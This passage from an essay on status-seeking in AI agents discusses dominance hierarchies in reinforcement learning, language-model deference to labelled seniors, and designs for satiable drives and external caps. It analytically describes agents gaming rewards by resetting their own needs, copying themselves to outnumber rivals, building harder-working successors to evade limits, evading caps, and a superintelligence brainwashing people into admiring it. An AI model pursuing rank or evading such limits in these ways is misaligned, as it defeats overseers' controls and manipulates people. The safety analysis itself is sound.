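| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 91.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 9 | 36 | 18 | 54 | 46 |
| 10 | 40 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 13 | 52 | 39 | 91 | 9 |
| 14 | 56 | 45.5 | 101.5 | None |

The work of watching challengers grows faster than their number because each newcomer could ally with any of the others. With 14 challengers, the agent can no longer watch them all.

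When an agent stops competing depends on why it wants the position. An agent that only wants the extra computing should give up when the tenth challenger arrives, because it would have 37.5 units left if it kept guarding the position and 40 if it resigned. An agent that values status for its own sake might continue with 13 challengers, even though it then has only 9 units for everything else, and stop only when its budget runs out.

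If the agent doubled its computing to 200 units, perhaps by running a second copy of itself, it could watch 21 challengers instead of 13. But if seven challengers each made one copy of themselves, there would be 14, one more than the agent could watch with its original 100 units.

The agent in this example starts every morning with a budget of 100 units, however hard it worked the day before. By contrast, a baboon who misses meals while guarding a female may still be short of energy the following week. Competition could therefore limit how many rivals an agent can hold off, yet leave it no weaker over time.

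### Hierarchies without bodies or a status drive

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that artificial agents can form hierarchies even when nobody has given them a drive for status. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the program paired the agents at random. Each agent saw only which opponent it had, then chose "hawk" (attack) or "dove" (yield), and received these points:

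| | Opponent yields | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0 | −2 |
| Agent attacks | 5 | −10 |

If an opponent attacks with probability q, attacking earns an average of 5 − 15q points and yielding earns −2q. Attacking therefore earns more only if q is below 5/13, or about 38 percent. An agent does best by attacking opponents that usually yield and yielding to those that usually attack. This can widen a small early difference between two agents until one always attacks and the other always yields.

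The populations settled into 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 contained a cycle, where A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The rest were linear rank orders. Which agent ranked highest seemed arbitrary.

Dominance relationships became weaker when Rachum and colleagues made it harder for the agents to tell opponents apart. The agents could also pass a hierarchy on. When two experienced agents joined four untrained ones, the untrained agents typically reproduced about 80 percent of the original dominance relationships among their four positions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

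These agents competed for points, and high rank was only a way to get them. This supports Byrnes's argument that anyone with preferences has a reason to lead, because leading helps satisfy all of them. An agent could therefore compete for rank without caring about status.

High rank also had no cost in this game. In a straight rank order, the top agent earns 5 points a round, the second earns 3.6 on average, and the bottom agent loses 2. Rachum and colleagues suggest adding "a cost for being dominant" in future work, because high rank in animals and people brings risks that may outweigh its benefits.

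A small cost per attack would probably change little. If each attack cost 1 point, the top agent would attack every round and earn 4 points per round, while the second would attack in four rounds out of five and average 2.8. The top agent would still earn the most. Attacking an opponent that always yields would become unprofitable only if each attack cost more than 5 points. High rank can therefore be costly for an artificial agent, as it is for many primates, without deterring the agent from attacking.

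In early tests with faster learning, agents kept one rank for a while and then moved to another. So rank can change without ageing, injury or exhaustion. But the agents differed only in what they had learned, so the game does not show how an agent with a real advantage would behave.

Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with real animals. Among both the agents and groups of 12 male mice, single individuals held the top and bottom ranks more clearly than the middle ones. This is weak evidence that the same process produces both hierarchies, because the researchers had chosen the learning rate that made the agents and mice look most alike.

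### Language models in senior and junior roles

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of references to rank, so they may have picked up some human habits around status. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested whether language models defer to a higher-status partner. Two models each rated how positive a film review was. Barkett then told each model both models' status, showed it the other's rating, and let it revise its own. Any move towards the partner's rating counted as deference.

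The table shows how often each model deferred, with roughly 500 trials for each pairing. GPT-4.1 nano is the more capable model.

| Pairing | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4.1 nanos, equal roles | 43% | 44% |
| Two GPT-4.1 nanos, first senior and second junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal roles | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano senior, GPT-3.5 Turbo junior | 37% | 78% |
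| GPT-4.1 nano junior, GPT-3.5 Turbo senior | 77% | 74% |

Roles clearly affected deference when the models were identical. But the prompts labeled one model the "senior expert and team leader" and specified whose judgment should take precedence. In a pilot study whose prompts described only credentials and expertise, the difference in deference was 6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Barkett concludes that the models were mostly following instructions about authority rather than responding to social cues about status.

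Barkett also concludes that differences in capability mattered more than roles. This is doubtful, because when roles were equal, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one. Both may have deferred more in mixed pairs because different models disagree more often. Two identical models may often give the same first rating, in which case neither can defer.

Deferring is different from seeking status. Neither model could do anything to gain a higher role, and neither lost anything by deferring. Both are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The experiment shows that language models can act out a hierarchy described to them, but it is no evidence that they want a higher place in it.

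### Designing a limit

Developers could replace the limits a body imposes with artificial ones, and one way is to give an agent several needs that compete with one another. A hungry baboon has a reason to stop competing for status and eat, which an agent driven only by status would lack. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that animals had to balance several needs at once to survive and reproduce, and that no comparable process selects for this ability in current AI systems.

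Some researchers have therefore proposed needs that an agent can satisfy, so that it stops once it has enough. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested such a design in small computer-generated mazes, where an agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent had three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew over time. The total drive D was the sum of the squares of the three needs:

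starting drive = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

At each step, the agent's reward was the fall in D. If a need grew, D rose and the reward was negative. Adding up all the steps gives the total:

total reward from needs = D at the start − D at the end

D cannot fall below zero, so an agent can earn at most 0.75 this way. Reaching the goal brought a separate reward.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. The reward still favoured completing the task, since the best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and still finish the maze, but the agents failed to learn this strategy.

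A limited drive for status could fail in the same way. If an agent could satisfy its wish for admiration by having copies of itself praise it, it might stop competing with its rivals but also stop doing useful work. This is an analogy, since none of Metoyer's agents had a social drive.

A large enough penalty for each reset restored learning of the task. Agents learned it in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01, and in every run with a penalty of 0.1.

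A need for status would also be hard to satisfy, because rank is relative. Ten agents can all have enough electricity, but if each were satisfied only by a place in the top three, seven would always have a reason to keep competing. A need for respect would be easier to satisfy, since one agent can gain respect without another losing it.

In *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) propose regulating how often an AI repeats an action, so that actions useful in moderation count as harmful when repeated too often. This could discourage a status-seeking agent from constantly challenging others, as exhaustion might discourage a chimpanzee from displaying all day. It would do little to stop an agent that could take over with a single well-planned move.

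Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that such restraint would last. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies have little reason to build lazy AI because it would be less profitable. They also think a very capable agent could get around its own laziness by building a harder-working agent to do the job.

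The argument about profit applies less well to status. A customer who pays an agent to write software wants it to work hard on the software, but has no reason to pay for the computing it uses to outrank other agents. Companies might therefore welcome a limit on competition between agents. The argument about building a harder-working agent is more serious, though it is a prediction about superintelligent AI, not an experimental result. An agent that wanted status for itself might also hesitate to create a tireless rival.

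Limits can also come from outside the agent. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models requested shares of a common resource. With no limit, a measure of how far requests exceeded real needs averaged 0.64 among copies of GPT-4.1 Mini that had the goal of maximising everyone's welfare. It fell to 0.07 with a visible cap, 0.02 with a hidden cap, and 0.04 with a price that rose with demand.

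Models that needed less than the cap requested exactly the cap in 16 of 256 decisions when it was visible, compared with 2 of 256 when it was hidden, so a known limit can become a target. The models were requesting resources, not rank, but the same rules could apply to the computing power or authority that comes with high rank. Unlike fatigue, an external limit does not depend on the agent's motivation, though a powerful enough agent might be able to change or evade the rules.

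### Leaving the drive out

A simpler solution would be to build agents without a status drive. Byrnes lists status-seeking, bloodlust and teenage angst among the human traits that people probably do not want in an advanced AI.

He would like to keep other effects of Approval Reward, which he thinks also leads people to be honest, help others and respect social norms. If status-seeking and honesty both come from the same reward, a programmer cannot simply delete one and keep the other.

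Byrnes's tentative solution depends on how an agent comes to take pride in something. An AI that learned its values by seeking a particular person's approval might learn to appear honest instead of being honest, and might lie or cheat for approval. He prefers to start with an AI that enjoys understanding things, hoping it would come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. He is unsure of the details, and nobody has tested the idea in a brain-like AI, because none exists.

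Leaving out the status drive would not end competition for rank either. The agents in Rachum's game had no such drive and competed because high rank earned them points. But leaving it out would change when an agent stopped competing. In the example of the guarded position, the agent without a status drive gave up at the tenth challenger, while the agent with one could continue to the thirteenth.

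### Whether other people were always the main limit

The argument from bodies is also weaker if other individuals restrain status-seekers more than their own bodies do. Much of the evidence from primates and people suggests that they do. Alpha mandrills, for example, lost their position sooner when they had more rivals, and a Tsimane man who pushes too hard for influence may lose it.

These limits work only if rivals or followers are strong enough to resist. In an imaginary dialogue by Byrnes, a pessimist argues that a desire for approval produces cooperation among people of similar power because they can catch and shame one another. A superintelligent AI that wanted admiration could instead brainwash people into admiring it. An optimist replies that people also behave well out of pride, even when nobody is likely to catch them, and that some leaders stay reasonable despite holding great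 power for decades.

Byrnes concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI is set up the right way. If the pessimist is right, an agent far more capable than everyone around it would be dangerous with or without a body. An agent among equals would still face challenges and coalitions, even though it never got tired.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of limit by changing Rachum's game. In some populations, the penalty for attacking would grow with each recent attack an agent had made, to simulate fatigue. In others, one agent would lose much less than its opponent whenever both attacked. If fatigue had little effect on how often agents attacked, but greater strength led an agent to attack everyone, the balance of power would be the more important limit, at least in that game.
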